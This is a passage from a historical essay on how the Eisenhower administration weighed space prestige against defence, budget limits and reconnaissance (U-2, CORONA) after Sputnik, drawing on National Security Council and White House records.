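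When Larson repeated his plea, Bronk suggested publicising what American scientists had already achieved, for instance in cancer research, but regretted that the press took little interest. Cutler wondered whether they might have announced that an American missile had flown 3,500 miles. Bronk's regret supported Larson's case more than his own, because he was admitting that a government cannot decide which achievements will impress other people. The meeting ended without a plan for the next breakthrough.

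### The economy as a defence

Eisenhower often spoke of the "long pull". He expected the Cold War to last about half a century and thought American economic strength would win it, according to History News Network's *Ike's Wise Restrained Response to Sputnik*. In January 1958 he told the Republican leaders that a country could do almost anything for one year, but that carrying a burden for thirty or forty years was entirely different. He said the government would have to impose controls if the economy could no longer readily provide what defence required. He did not think the answer was simply to give the armed forces "another ten billion dollars".

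Eisenhower thought heavy spending could defeat its own purpose in two ways, which he described to his secretary of state early in 1958 in *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*. Americans might become so tired of the expense that they refused to pay even for necessary arms. Or the government might keep the money coming through political and economic controls that amounted to a dangerous degree of regimentation. He also warned of the second danger in a letter to the financier Frank Altschul, which Wagner quotes. He wrote that the country was defending a way of life that depended on private effort, and that becoming anything like a "garrison state" would weaken everything it was striving to defend.

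A balanced budget was part of this doctrine, though not an absolute rule. In Oklahoma City Eisenhower promised that Americans would not "sacrifice security to worship a balanced budget", though he called balancing the budget over the long term an indispensable aid to a strong economy. He achieved three surpluses, but in fiscal 1959 the government ran a deficit of about $13 billion, the largest of his presidency. Extra military spending can explain only a small part of it, since on Erickson's figures the defence budget rose from $44.5 billion to $46.6 billion that year. The recession of 1957–58 contributed more by reducing tax receipts.

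The deficit hardened Eisenhower's attitude to space. Late in 1959 he told Keith Glennan, the head of NASA, that he would have to regard his administration as discredited if he approved another unbalanced budget. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959) also records Eisenhower's dislike of a space programme that kept "growing and growing with no foreseeable limit". Soviet spacecraft had by then struck the Moon and photographed its far side, but Eisenhower did not want to justify American plans by either event, because he thought the real question was what the United States itself should do. He still held this view in December 1960, when, according to NASA, he said he would not "hock his jewels" to send people to the Moon.

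The doctrine is a good reason to limit total spending, but it does not show that a space first is a bad purchase. At the January meeting, William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern about money. He wanted an American satellite in orbit soon, to keep demands on the budget from "going hog wild". Eisenhower later unintentionally gave him some support when he told Glennan that Sputnik had caused a surge in defence spending from which the country had not recovered. Wagner puts the increase at about $2 billion, which is some eighteen times the total approved cost of Vanguard, and attributes it to Sputnik, a gloomy report on civil defence and claims of a missile gap.

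An earlier American satellite might therefore have saved some of the $2 billion, though not all of it, because the Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 would have caused alarm anyway. Even a modest share of that money would have paid for a backup launch on the Army's rocket. Eisenhower considered the cost of competing but, at least in 1957, gave too little thought to how much Congress would spend if the Soviets launched first.

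### Prestige in *Introduction to Outer Space*

The President's Science Advisory Committee gave prestige as one of four reasons for a country to go into space, along with curiosity, scientific observation and defence, in a pamphlet published on 26 March 1958. For defence, the committee wanted the United States to make sure that nobody used space to endanger it, and to be ready to use space to defend itself. Eisenhower had asked for the study and wrote a foreword recommending it to all Americans.

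The committee wrote that the government must take all four into account, but it did not say how much weight to give each. Eisenhower and Larson could both have accepted the list. The description of prestige suited Eisenhower better than Larson, because the committee said prestige came from being "strong and bold in space technology", and a country could earn that reputation with a steady record of good satellites, without being first. But by connecting prestige with confidence in American arms, the committee made it harder to dismiss prestige as mere vanity.

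According to the pamphlet, scientists could use the powerful rockets the military was already developing for its own needs, at an additional cost that "need not be exorbitant", though it would not be small. This works only for missions that a military rocket can perform. Killian and two colleagues explained the difficulty to Republican leaders that spring, according to Minnich's notes in another *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* (1958). A given rocket could carry its heaviest load into orbit round the earth, a much lighter one to the Moon and a lighter one still to Mars. More spectacular destinations would therefore sooner require a rocket that the armed forces had no use for.

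The committee sorted the work into "early", "later" and "still later", without dates, because it did not know how large an effort the country would make. Physics, weather observation and a first minimal contact with the Moon were in the "early" group. Human flight in orbit was the last item under "later", and human exploration of the Moon was under "still later". The order followed scientific interest and technical difficulty. The committee did not consider which of these the Soviet Union was likely to do first, the question Larson would have asked.

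In its conclusion, the committee repeated Bronk's concern in milder terms, saying it would be against the national interest to advance space science by weakening other research. It also expected failures, since rockets were working at the limit of their capacity, and advised the government to be modest in its announcements and "quietly bold" in carrying out its plans. This was wise advice for a scientific programme but less useful to an official like Larson, whose job was to impress foreign audiences.

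### One defeat or several

Eisenhower moved some way towards Larson's view in early 1958. Goodpaster's earlier *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records him saying on 21 January that the Vanguard and Jupiter-C satellite programmes belonged in the highest priority group. The next day the council gave the same rank to other satellites of "key political, scientific, psychological or military import", according to Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* (1958). On 4 February, according to a record that Erickson quotes, Eisenhower stressed that it was important for the United States to choose the activities in which to compete with the Soviets "and to beat them". He said the country should not try to excel in everything, but that appearances were sometimes at least as significant as reality.

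That is close to what Larson had asked for in October. Eisenhower and Larson still disagreed about which contests were worth entering. On the same day, Eisenhower dismissed a proposal for a lunar probe, saying that he would rather have a good missile than hit the Moon, where the country had no enemies. Wagner concedes that Eisenhower may have been exaggerating for the congressional leaders who were listening.

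Eisenhower and Larson disagreed more deeply about how to count the losses. Eisenhower judged each Soviet achievement separately, by what it added to Soviet knowledge or power, and he concluded correctly that Sputnik added very little. Larson was concerned with the cumulative effect. He could accept that the first defeat did little harm and still believe that the fifth would do a great deal, because people who see one side win repeatedly begin to draw conclusions about the two countries as a whole.

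If two countries are equally good at rocketry and each contest between them is even, a given country has only a one in 32 chance of losing five in a row. An onlooker who sees this happen has some reason to think that the countries were not equal.

Eisenhower could have answered that the contests were not independent. The National Security Council's *NSC 5918 US Policy on Outer Space* (1959) listed four Soviet successes: the first satellite, the first probe to escape the earth's gravity, the first to strike the Moon and the first pictures of its far side. All four relied on versions of the same rocket, the R-7, so an expert could treat them largely as repeated evidence of that rocket's power, which Eisenhower had acknowledged from the start. But most newspaper readers did not know about the shared rocket, and the council concluded that the four successes had brought "substantial and enduring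 gains in Soviet prestige".

Eisenhower's reply also addressed a different audience from the one Larson had in mind. Eisenhower wanted a military posture that the Russians would respect, and Soviet leaders could judge American bombers and missiles without much help from satellites. Larson was thinking of people in other countries, who had less information and might choose sides based on what they saw in the news. Eisenhower's claim that military strength was enough assumed that these people's opinions mattered little or would eventually follow the real balance of power. Larson rejected that assumption, and nothing Eisenhower said on 10 October gave him a reason to change his mind.

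Eisenhower was not always confident of this himself. In his letter to Dulles, he wrote that the most dangerous situation then developing was that the world was beginning to believe Soviet claims, which he feared could leave the United States isolated. As remedies, he proposed keeping the American public well informed and seeking reliable agreements with Moscow, but he did not mention space.

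## What did the administration put ahead of prestige?

Eisenhower wanted a military that Soviet leaders would respect, but he could not judge how strong it had to be until he knew what weapons they had. In the mid-1950s his officials knew very little about those weapons. He therefore put two things ahead of space firsts: reconnaissance, first by aircraft and then by satellite, and missiles that an attacker could not easily destroy.

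### Surprise attack and the Killian report

In August 1953, the best pictures American intelligence had of the Soviet interior were ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War, and they showed only the country west of the Urals. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), the agency's own history, reports that there was little other intelligence because Soviet border security kept out most agents and, from 1950, Soviet fighters attacked American aircraft that came near the frontier.

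That same month the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb. An American attaché had also seen a new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at an airfield near Moscow. Early in 1954, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, warned that a surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of the Strategic Air Command's bombers, which would have carried out any American nuclear retaliation. RAND analysts explained in another study that the bombers stood on a few soft, almost undefended bases. The warning system had large gaps, and crews would be too slow to get their aircraft away.

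Eisenhower raised the danger with his science advisers in March 1954, and Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers to study it. They held 307 meetings in twenty weeks and reported on 14 February 1955. They asked the National Security Council to recognise the ICBM as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority" (quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation). They also wanted a missile with a 1,500-mile range, better protection for the bombers and more "hard facts" behind intelligence estimates.

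The Technological Capabilities Panel wanted better intelligence to reduce the danger of "gross overestimation" of the Soviet threat as well as underestimation, according to the text in the Office of the Historian's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. Underestimating Soviet forces could leave the country open to attack. Overestimating them would waste money on unneeded weapons, which gave Eisenhower, who cared about the budget, a second reason to want better intelligence.

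Killian's panel wanted a very small satellite at once. It also hoped for large surveillance satellites, but thought these would have to wait for the ICBM's rocket engines. The CIA agreed, but in its comments it wrote mainly about publicity, predicting "incalculable prestige" for the first nation to launch a satellite. The administration heard the case for hurrying from its intelligence officials as well as from Rockefeller.

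### What the U-2 could see

Land led the panel's work on intelligence. In the summer of 1954 he came across an aircraft design by Lockheed's Kelly Johnson that the Air Force had rejected. It was essentially a glider with a single jet engine. Johnson gave up the strength that military aircraft needed for sharp turns, which saved enough weight for the plane to fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters.

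Land and Killian took the idea to Eisenhower that November, and he approved it after asking many hard questions. He gave the project to the CIA because he and his advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside Soviet territory could lead to war. The aircraft became the U-2, and Lockheed built the first 20 for about $19 million, according to figures published by the National Security Archive. That was about a sixth of Vanguard's approved cost, although it excluded the engines, which the Air Force supplied.

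The U-2 proved its value almost at once. In July 1956 pilots photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Eisenhower could now refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52 bombers, but he could not tell Congress why, and some members suspected him of lowering the estimates to save money.

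The CIA had expected the U-2 to fly virtually undetected for a year or more. Soviet radar operators tracked it from the first flights, Moscow protested, and on 10 July Eisenhower ordered a halt. He later allowed more flights but approved each one himself, and once let more than sixteen months pass between flights. In four years, pilots made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union and photographed about 1.3 million square miles, or 15 per cent of the country.

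A U-2 could photograph only a strip on either side of its route, and only in clear weather. Its pictures could prove that a base was empty, but not that the Soviet Union had no missiles elsewhere. Analysts narrowed the search by assuming that the R-7 was too big to move except by rail, so planners sent pilots along the railway lines. The far north remained a problem because cloud often covered it.

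Eisenhower rationed U-2 flights largely because he worried about what other people would think. In October 1956 he told officials that the country had worked for years to persuade the world that "we are not truculent and do not want war". In February 1960 he said that his reputation for honesty was his one tremendous asset at the coming Paris summit. If the Soviets captured a U-2, he said, they could put it on display in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness. He therefore did care about prestige. He was willing to give up intelligence to protect a reputation for peacefulness and honesty, but not to win a reputation for being first in space.

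By then the flights had become more dangerous. On 14 March, a CIA officer passed on an Air Force assessment that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile had a high probability of hitting a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. Soviet radar detected the next flight, on 9 April, very early, yet the CIA's planners did not recommend stopping. Pedlow and Welzenbach blame overconfidence and the appeal of the intelligence each flight could gather. Eisenhower allowed one more flight, provided it took place no later than 1 May.

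Bad weather delayed the U-2 flight until May 1, 1960. Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan to make the first crossing of the whole Soviet Union, from south to north. His route included northern railways where analysts suspected that the Soviets were building an ICBM base. Before he got there, a missile exploded just behind his aircraft at 70,500 feet near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Farmers detained him after he parachuted to the ground, and Soviet officials soon joined them.

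American officials assumed that no pilot could have survived. On 3 May NASA announced that a weather aircraft was missing over Turkey and that its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev released what he knew a little at a time, which encouraged the Americans to stick to this story until he revealed that the pilot, Powers, was alive. Within ten days the wreckage was on display, much as Eisenhower had feared. The Paris summit collapsed, and Eisenhower banned further flights over the Soviet Union.

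Pedlow and Welzenbach conclude that the U-2 did more good than harm to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, because without its photographs Eisenhower would have found it much harder to resist a large arms build-up. The bomber episode supports their conclusion. But for good diplomatic reasons he had allowed so few flights that most of the Soviet Union was still unphotographed when they ended.

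### CORONA, from proposal to first film

Killian and Land brought Eisenhower a possible replacement for the U-2 on 7 February 1958, a week after Explorer 1 reached orbit. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that day describes a satellite that would circle the earth three times, taking photographs, and then eject a capsule with the film. The satellite would send no radio signals that might reveal its presence. When Eisenhower asked how the capsule would be recovered, Killian said it could come down within a chosen area of ten square miles, where the Navy would collect it.

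Land expected the satellite's camera to show nothing smaller than 50 to 100 feet across, while an aircraft's camera could show an object four feet across. He proposed using the satellite to find places that deserved a closer look by other means. He also thought secrecy was of the utmost importance. The Soviets could easily fool the camera with dummies if they knew the satellite was coming.

Eisenhower wanted only a handful of people to know about the satellite project. He gave the CIA complete control of its intelligence side, but Goodpaster suspected a misunderstanding about who would build the satellite. Killian and Land meant the Air Force to be in charge, but Eisenhower told Goodpaster emphatically that he wanted the Pentagon's new space agency to run the project and do "what CIA wanted them to do". In practice the CIA and the Air Force became partners, with Bissell leading the CIA's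 side.

The Air Force was already working on a more ambitious satellite, later called Sentry, that would develop its film in orbit, scan the pictures and send them down by radio. But this method could deliver only a few pictures a day. A capsule could bring back thousands of feet of film at once, though nobody had yet returned an object from orbit intact.

The satellite travelled over the poles while the earth turned beneath it, so successive orbits crossed different parts of the Soviet Union. Its camera swept from side to side across the line of flight and wound the exposed film into the capsule. At the end of the mission the satellite released the capsule, and a small rocket slowed it enough to fall out of orbit. A shield protected it from the heat of reentry. The capsule then opened a parachute near Hawaii, and the crew of a transport aircraft tried to catch the parachute with a trailing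 hook.

The government could not hide launches from the California coast, so it announced them under the name Discoverer, as tests of satellite engineering and of ways to bring living things back from space. One flight carried four black mice. Scientists asked awkward questions about experiments that hardly existed. The administration also had to explain a long series of failures to the public, but could not reveal why the project deserved such patience.

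The first Discoverer flew on 28 February 1959. On the second, in April, the capsule came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and nobody found it. *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the failures that followed. Two satellites missed their orbits in June because their engines produced too little thrust. Two more missions failed in August, after which the team stopped flying and found that the capsule's equipment had got colder than its designers allowed for. The next two flights had camera and other technical problems, and two more launches failed in February 1960.

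Part of the trouble was the film, which became brittle in a vacuum and snapped. Eastman Kodak replaced it with a polyester film that was tougher and lighter. Even so, none of the first twelve flights, eight of which carried cameras, brought back a capsule. Eisenhower and Allen Dulles asked questions about the failures, but they did not cancel the programme.

Discoverer 13, a CORONA flight launched on 10 August 1960, carried an American flag instead of a camera. The Navy recovered its capsule from the sea the next day, the first time anyone had retrieved an object from orbit. The Soviets recovered a capsule with two dogs on board nine days later. Eisenhower had not asked CORONA for a space first, but he accepted the flag at the White House in front of reporters.

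On 19 August, an Air Force crew caught the Discoverer 14 capsule in midair. Its 3,000 feet of film covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a quarter more than all the U-2 flights combined. The CIA's *About CORONA* also says this one mission produced more imagery than all earlier U-2 flights. The mission took about a day and put no pilot at risk, and after Sputnik, Moscow could hardly object to the overflight.

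The U-2 still took much more detailed pictures. *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which later ran American spy satellites, puts the smallest object visible on the early satellite film at 40 feet. This was slightly better than Land had promised but ten times coarser than the U-2's pictures. An analyst could find an airfield or a railway leading to a launch site, but could not always identify what stood there. For counting large missile bases in a huge country, wide coverage was more useful than fine detail, and analysts soon used the film to lower their estimates of Soviet missiles.

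CORONA took longer than Eisenhower had expected. In February 1959, before the first Discoverer had flown, he told his defence officials that the satellite was "coming along nicely" and that they should keep U-2 flights to a minimum until it was ready. Quarles warned that this might take two years. It took eighteen months, during which the United States lost Powers's U-2. Engineering problems caused the delay. The programme had enough money and, as the priority lists show, strong official support.

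### What had the highest priority

Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest priority in September 1955, on the Killian panel's advice. In a council discussion reproduced by NASA, Quarles explained that this meant the secretary of defense could order the missile ahead so that no other priority programme would interfere with it, unless he decided otherwise. When two projects needed the same engineers or test stands, the ICBM would normally get them.

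Despite the priority given to missiles, Eisenhower was willing to economise on them as well as on satellites before Sputnik. In the summer of 1957 the council kept Atlas, the main ICBM, at the top of the ranking but asked the Pentagon to look for savings in overtime, according to a CIA (1960) file of earlier missile decisions. The council also lowered the priority of Titan, the alternative ICBM, to save money.

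Sputnik changed this. The list that Gleason recorded in January 1958 put the following programmes above all others, in no order among themselves:

- the Atlas and Titan ICBMs
- Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range missiles
- Polaris, the submarine missile
- a defence against incoming missiles
- the Vanguard and Jupiter-C scientific satellites
- other satellites that the secretary of defense judged to be of key importance

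Cutler reminded the council in his *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting* that the new ranking for the missiles covered getting them into service as well as developing them. But so many programmes now had "highest priority" that the ranking could no longer settle disputes between them. It chiefly gave the whole group precedence over the Pentagon's other work.

By spring 1959, several American satellites were in orbit and the International Geophysical Year was over. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, proposed removing Vanguard and Jupiter-C from the priority list and adding Sentry, Discoverer and Mercury, the project to put a person in orbit. Eisenhower approved the changes on 27 April, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. He also took over the secretary of defense's power to set priorities among space programmes, with advice from the National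 Aeronautics and Space Council.

Two of the three additions were therefore reconnaissance satellites. The note was top secret but still described Discoverer only as a project for "satellite guidance and recovery", which suggests how closely officials guarded its purpose. Mercury is harder to reconcile with Eisenhower's priorities, because photographing Soviet bases and deterring an attack did not require a person in orbit.

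### Missiles that could survive an attack

Eisenhower wanted missiles but had little interest in matching the Soviet Union one for one. At a council meeting on 4 August 1955, Harold Stassen pointed out that the United States had bases much closer to the Soviet Union than the Soviets had to American cities. A 1,500-mile missile in Europe could therefore cancel the advantage if the Soviet Union was first to build a 5,500-mile intercontinental missile (ICBM). Eisenhower agreed in general, but thought the American ICBM must also go ahead because the country might lose those bases. This led to the development of two 1,500-mile missiles, Thor and Jupiter.

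Eisenhower was appalled by the idea of very large numbers of missiles. He said that if each side could fire a thousand a day at the other, he would want to leave for Argentina. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him asking for a few missiles as a threat, "but not 1000 or more". He believed a war on that scale would destroy free government in the United States, so having more missiles could not make it worth fighting.

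The programme soon grew well beyond a few missiles. In January 1958, William Holaday, the Pentagon's director of guided missiles, showed the National Security Council charts listing 393 intermediate-range missiles, 173 Polaris missiles and 272 ICBMs, according to minutes published by the advocacy group ICAAD. Hardly any were ready for use, so these must have been plans. In *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting*, Holaday was confident that the services could meet the faster schedule adopted after Sputnik. A month later, the Pentagon approved development of Minuteman, a much simpler ICBM.

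| Missile | Fuel | Where it was based | First in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Liquid | Mostly at or near ground level at first | 1959 |
| Titan | Liquid | Underground, raised to the surface to fire | 1962 |
| Polaris | Solid | Submarines at sea | 1960 |
| Minuteman | Solid | Underground, fired from its silo | 1962 |

Atlas and the first Titan burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to load the oxygen shortly before launch. Solid fuel could stay in a missile for years, ready to fire within minutes, and was safer in a submarine. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* records York telling the council how Polaris had replaced a plan to send Jupiter to sea. In 1956 scientists had found that improved nuclear warheads would allow a missile four-tenths the size of Jupiter to do the same job.

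As American warheads became lighter, the armed forces needed smaller rockets. This made the American force better but did nothing for prestige in space, because a small rocket in a silo or a submarine could not put a person into orbit. The Soviets had built the R-7 to carry a heavy warhead, so it could also lift heavy satellites.

A force that can survive an attack deters even an attacker with a larger force, because the attacker must expect retaliation. In *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, Brockway McMillan asked how much force the Soviet Union would need to destroy the American striking force. Better defences would increase the amount needed.

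Suppose an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying an unprotected launcher. An attacker who wants to be at least 90 per cent sure of destroying it must fire four missiles. If concrete and earth reduce the chance to one in ten, he needs 22. Doubling a force of 100 unprotected launchers would raise the number of missiles he needs from 400 to 800, but protecting the original 100 would raise it to 2,200. If the launchers are on submarines at sea, he does not know where to aim.

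This reasoning helped Eisenhower resist demands for more of the early liquid-fuelled missiles while he waited for Polaris and Minuteman. McElroy defended the policy before the Senate in February 1959, saying any Soviet lead would be temporary because the United States was concentrating on more advanced solid-fuelled weapons.

The weak point was the period before those weapons arrived. Until the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, American deterrence depended mainly on the bombers that RAND had found so vulnerable. *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* warned that the proposed anti-missile system could not help protect the retaliatory force before 1964 or 1965. In February 1959, Eisenhower told his defence officials that the Soviets could not soon build enough ICBMs for a disarming first strike. He was right, although no U-2 had photographed the Soviet Union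 for almost a year.

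## How far did the administration give way, and where did it stop?

Between November 1957 and the end of 1960, Eisenhower agreed to six measures that went beyond the programme he had defended after Sputnik. He let the Army launch a satellite, created NASA and signed a law that put federal money into education. He also approved Mercury, the SCORE radio broadcast from orbit, and the transfer to NASA of Saturn, a rocket too large for any clear military need. He would not go beyond Mercury in human spaceflight. In December 1960 his advisers told him that landing people on the Moon would cost between $33.5 billion and $46 billion, and he saw no reason to pay it.

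Nearly all of the six measures had some use besides prestige, so it is hard to separate what Eisenhower conceded from what he would have done anyway. Mercury and Saturn are the hardest to reconcile with his rule that a project must be worth its cost without the prestige.

### The Army's satellite and the education act

Five days after Sputnik 2 reached orbit in November 1957, the Defense Department told the Army to prepare a Jupiter-C for a satellite launch. Von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 less than three months later. It became the first American satellite because Vanguard had exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras.

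This was a small concession. The administration was buying the backup rocket it had turned down in 1955 and 1956, when that rocket might have launched the first satellite. It gave up the separation between the scientific satellite and military hardware, but that separation mattered less now that Sputnik had passed over other countries without objection. Explorer 1 also had scientific value. It carried a radiation counter designed by James Van Allen of the University of Iowa, who used its readings and those of Explorer 3 to identify belts of charged particles around the earth.

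After Sputnik, many Americans believed that Soviet schools were producing more and better engineers. Eisenhower disliked federal involvement in schools, but on 2 September 1958 he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. He called it an emergency measure that would end after four years. He gave way more on the role of the federal government than on prestige, because the country would benefit from trained scientists whether or not it led the Soviet Union in space.

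### Why a civilian agency ran the space programme

Eisenhower did not at first want a separate space agency. On 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders that he wanted to avoid duplication and that the Defense Department should have priority. Killian's *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (1957) had also described it as "entirely feasible" for the Pentagon to sponsor both military and civilian research. The Pentagon already had the engines, test stands and launch sites.

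Killian reported that many scientists objected to military sponsorship of space research. They feared that military sponsors would fund only research with a narrow military purpose, and thought that the United States would appear to the world to be "tailoring all space research to military ends". One alternative was to give the work to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the research body that later became the core of NASA. Killian worried, though, that a large programme might spoil a small and successful organisation. He wanted a programme that would attract the best scientists and not just the "space cadets".

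Vice President Nixon made the same point about foreign opinion at the February meeting, and Eisenhower came to agree. He approved the plan on 5 March, and a bill reached Congress on 2 April. As with the U-2 flights, he wanted the country to look peaceful. He also wanted the public to see space and defense as separate. On 5 May 1960 his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told the National Security Council that officials must keep space activities apart from military needs when they discussed missiles in public. According to the National Security Council (1960) minutes, Eisenhower replied that this separation was one of the reasons for creating NASA. If people saw Moon probes as a measure of missile strength, every Soviet probe would bring new demands for arms.

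Congress wrote eight objectives into the act that created NASA. One was to preserve the role of the United States "as a leader" in space science and technology, which did not require the country to lead in everything. The act left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. Congress also added the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which the administration's bill had not included. By the end of 1960 the council had not functioned for a year, and Eisenhower had recommended abolishing it.

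### Mercury and SCORE

In March 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee put human flight in orbit last in its group of "later" projects. That August Eisenhower assigned human spaceflight to NASA rather than the Air Force. NASA approved Project Mercury in October, within a week of opening.

In drafting its first space policy in June 1958, the administration argued for crewed flight partly because no uncrewed flight could match its "psychological effect on the peoples of the world". It gave two other reasons, neither of them urgent: human judgement would eventually be needed to make full use of space, and American explorers might be needed to contest a Soviet claim to own another planet.

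In December 1960 a panel of Eisenhower's science advisers, led by the Brown University chemist Donald Hornig, found that the "chief justification" for Mercury's timetable was the political desire to be first to put a person in orbit, or at least a close second. Eisenhower had put Larson off when he suggested such a goal in October 1957, but NASA was working on it a year later. (Logsdon reprints the panel's report in *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*.)

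Eisenhower did limit the cost. Mercury used the Atlas, which the Air Force was building anyway, and the panel expected the project to cost about $350 million. But relying on the Atlas was risky, because it had barely enough thrust to lift the capsule and left the engineers little weight to spare for the astronaut's safety.

SCORE cost much less. On 18 December 1958 the Pentagon put an entire Atlas missile into orbit, carrying a tape recorder and radio equipment that transmitted a Christmas message of peace from Eisenhower. The missile weighed nearly four tonnes, about three times as much as Sputnik 3, which the Soviet Union had launched in May. Most of that was empty rocket, and the equipment weighed only about 70 kilograms. But newspapers had been comparing satellites by weight, and the United States had always lost. Officials kept the plan secret until the launch had succeeded, since Eisenhower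 had concluded in 1957 that the government should not brag in advance. The flight also met his test of usefulness by showing that a satellite could store and relay messages, but that does not explain why it carried a greeting from the president.

### Saturn's transfer to NASA

Von Braun's team had begun work on Saturn for the Pentagon in 1958. To save time, they planned to cluster existing engines instead of waiting for a single engine of the same power. They designed the first version to put about 19,000 pounds into low orbit.

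In October 1959, Glennan and McElroy asked Eisenhower to move the rocket and von Braun's team from the Army to NASA. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that meeting gives the case for the transfer. The armed forces had no clear requirement for so large a rocket, but NASA did. The government was paying for two "super-boosters", each expected to cost about $750 million, and merging them would cut the total from $1.5 billion to between $750 million and $1 billion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep the team in the Defense Department, and Gates warned that many officers expected to need such a rocket one day. Eisenhower saw no sense in a separate military project and approved the transfer.

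His reasons went well beyond saving money. He called the super-booster the key to "a leading position in space activities" and to successful competition. He then divided space work into three parts: the United States had to get what defence needed, it should have an orderly scientific programme, and it should make a real advance so that it did "not have to be ashamed no matter what other countries do". The third part required the super-booster.

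Eisenhower accepted part of Larson's argument, but he recalled his military principle of attacking one main objective at a time and asked for a "caustic" review of the rest of the space budget. The choice of objective was sound, because the Soviet firsts all depended on the power of one rocket, the R-7. At the council meeting in May 1960, Gates said the Pentagon had been right to choose smaller engines for Atlas, but that this had left the country without large rockets for space.

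People who knew the programme disagreed about whether Saturn was worth having for anything but prestige. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist advising Kennedy after the 1960 election, called it "a prestige item" in a memorandum that Logsdon also reprints. He thought the country needed Saturn only to put a person on the Moon before the Russians or soon after them. Hornig's panel, however, wrote that even without astronauts, a later version of Saturn, the C-2, was the smallest rocket that could carry adequate instruments for a close study of Venus and Mars. The panel had the better case on Saturn's usefulness, but Neustadt was closer to the truth about its urgency, because a purely scientific programme could have waited for the more powerful single engine that was also in development.

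### How NASA's budget grew

In December 1960 Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, gave the National Security Council figures for the agency's budget authority, the amount it could commit to spend. The figures are in the council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 470th NSC Meeting* (1960). Each fiscal year then began on 1 July of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget authority | Increase on previous year |
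|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $338.9 million | |
| 1960 | $523.6 million | 54 per cent |
| 1961 | $915.0 million | 75 per cent |
| 1962 (planned) | $1,159.2 million | 27 per cent |

NASA's budget more than tripled in three years, partly because the agency took over work that other agencies had paid for. Saturn alone accounted for about $140 million in 1961, more than a third of that year's increase. NASA's staff rose from just over 9,000 to a planned 18,900, and Glennan told the council that fewer than 2,000 of these were new to the federal payroll. Neustadt avoids counting such transfers as growth by adding civilian and military space programmes together. On his count, the total more than doubled, from $849 million in 1959 to nearly $2 billion in 1962.

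The budget also exceeded the administration's forecasts. In January 1960 officials expected NASA to need $802 million for 1961 and $1,031 million for 1962. Within weeks Eisenhower asked Congress to add $113 million to the 1961 figure, mostly for large rockets. He complained about the budget's growth but was partly responsible for it, because he had told Glennan to speed up the rockets' development.

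### What the written policy asked for

The administration approved two general statements of space policy after Sputnik. The first was NSC 5814/1, the National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (August 1958). It began by admitting that the Soviet Union had "surpassed the United States and the Free World" in space, and warned that if the Soviets kept their lead, they could use it to undermine American prestige and leadership. The second statement, which officials had circulated in draft as NSC 5918, replaced it in January 1960.

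The drafters had trouble deciding how far ahead the United States needed to be.

| Text | What the United States should seek |
|---|---|
| One version in the June 1958 draft | To be "at least on a par with" any other nation |
| NSC 5814/1, approved August 1958 | To be "a recognized leader in this field" |
| NSC 5918, draft of December 1959 | "Over-all U.S. superiority", though not in every activity |
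| Policy approved in January 1960 | "The advantages which come from successful achievements in space" |

The wording of space policy became more ambitious and then much less so. During 1959, the National Aeronautics and Space Council's *NASC Paper* proposed seeking "a position of supremacy". In the December draft of the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), a footnote to the passage on superiority reads "Budget wants to delete". The Bureau of the Budget also objected to a promise to reach the policy's goals "at the earliest practicable time". It won on both points. The approved text omits superiority and replaces the second phrase with "as soon as reasonably practicable". The changes mattered to the Bureau, which was trying to limit spending, because NASA could have cited a promise of superiority in every future budget request.

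The military had also tried to narrow the policy. In August 1958 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that leadership in civilian space activities mainly produced prestige, while leadership in military ones was a matter of national survival. The Defense Department and others had proposed a paragraph giving first place to deterrence. The council removed it, and some officials who prepared the draft thought other paragraphs already covered the point. The council also stated that nothing in the paper affected the existing priority list, so missiles and reconnaissance satellites stayed at the top.

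The Marshall Institute's *Eisenhower Directive* reproduces the 1960 policy's rule for choosing projects. To reduce the psychological advantage the Soviet Union had gained, officials were to select one or more current or planned projects that had "intrinsic military, scientific or technological value" and promised "a demonstrably effective advantage over the Soviets". They were to stress these projects as far as a solid overall programme allowed.

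Under the rule, NASA can use prestige to choose between useful projects. If a weather satellite and a study of the upper atmosphere are both worth their cost, NASA can favour the satellite because people everywhere will admire pictures of storms from space. But NASA cannot add a project whose only merit is that the Soviets have not done it yet.

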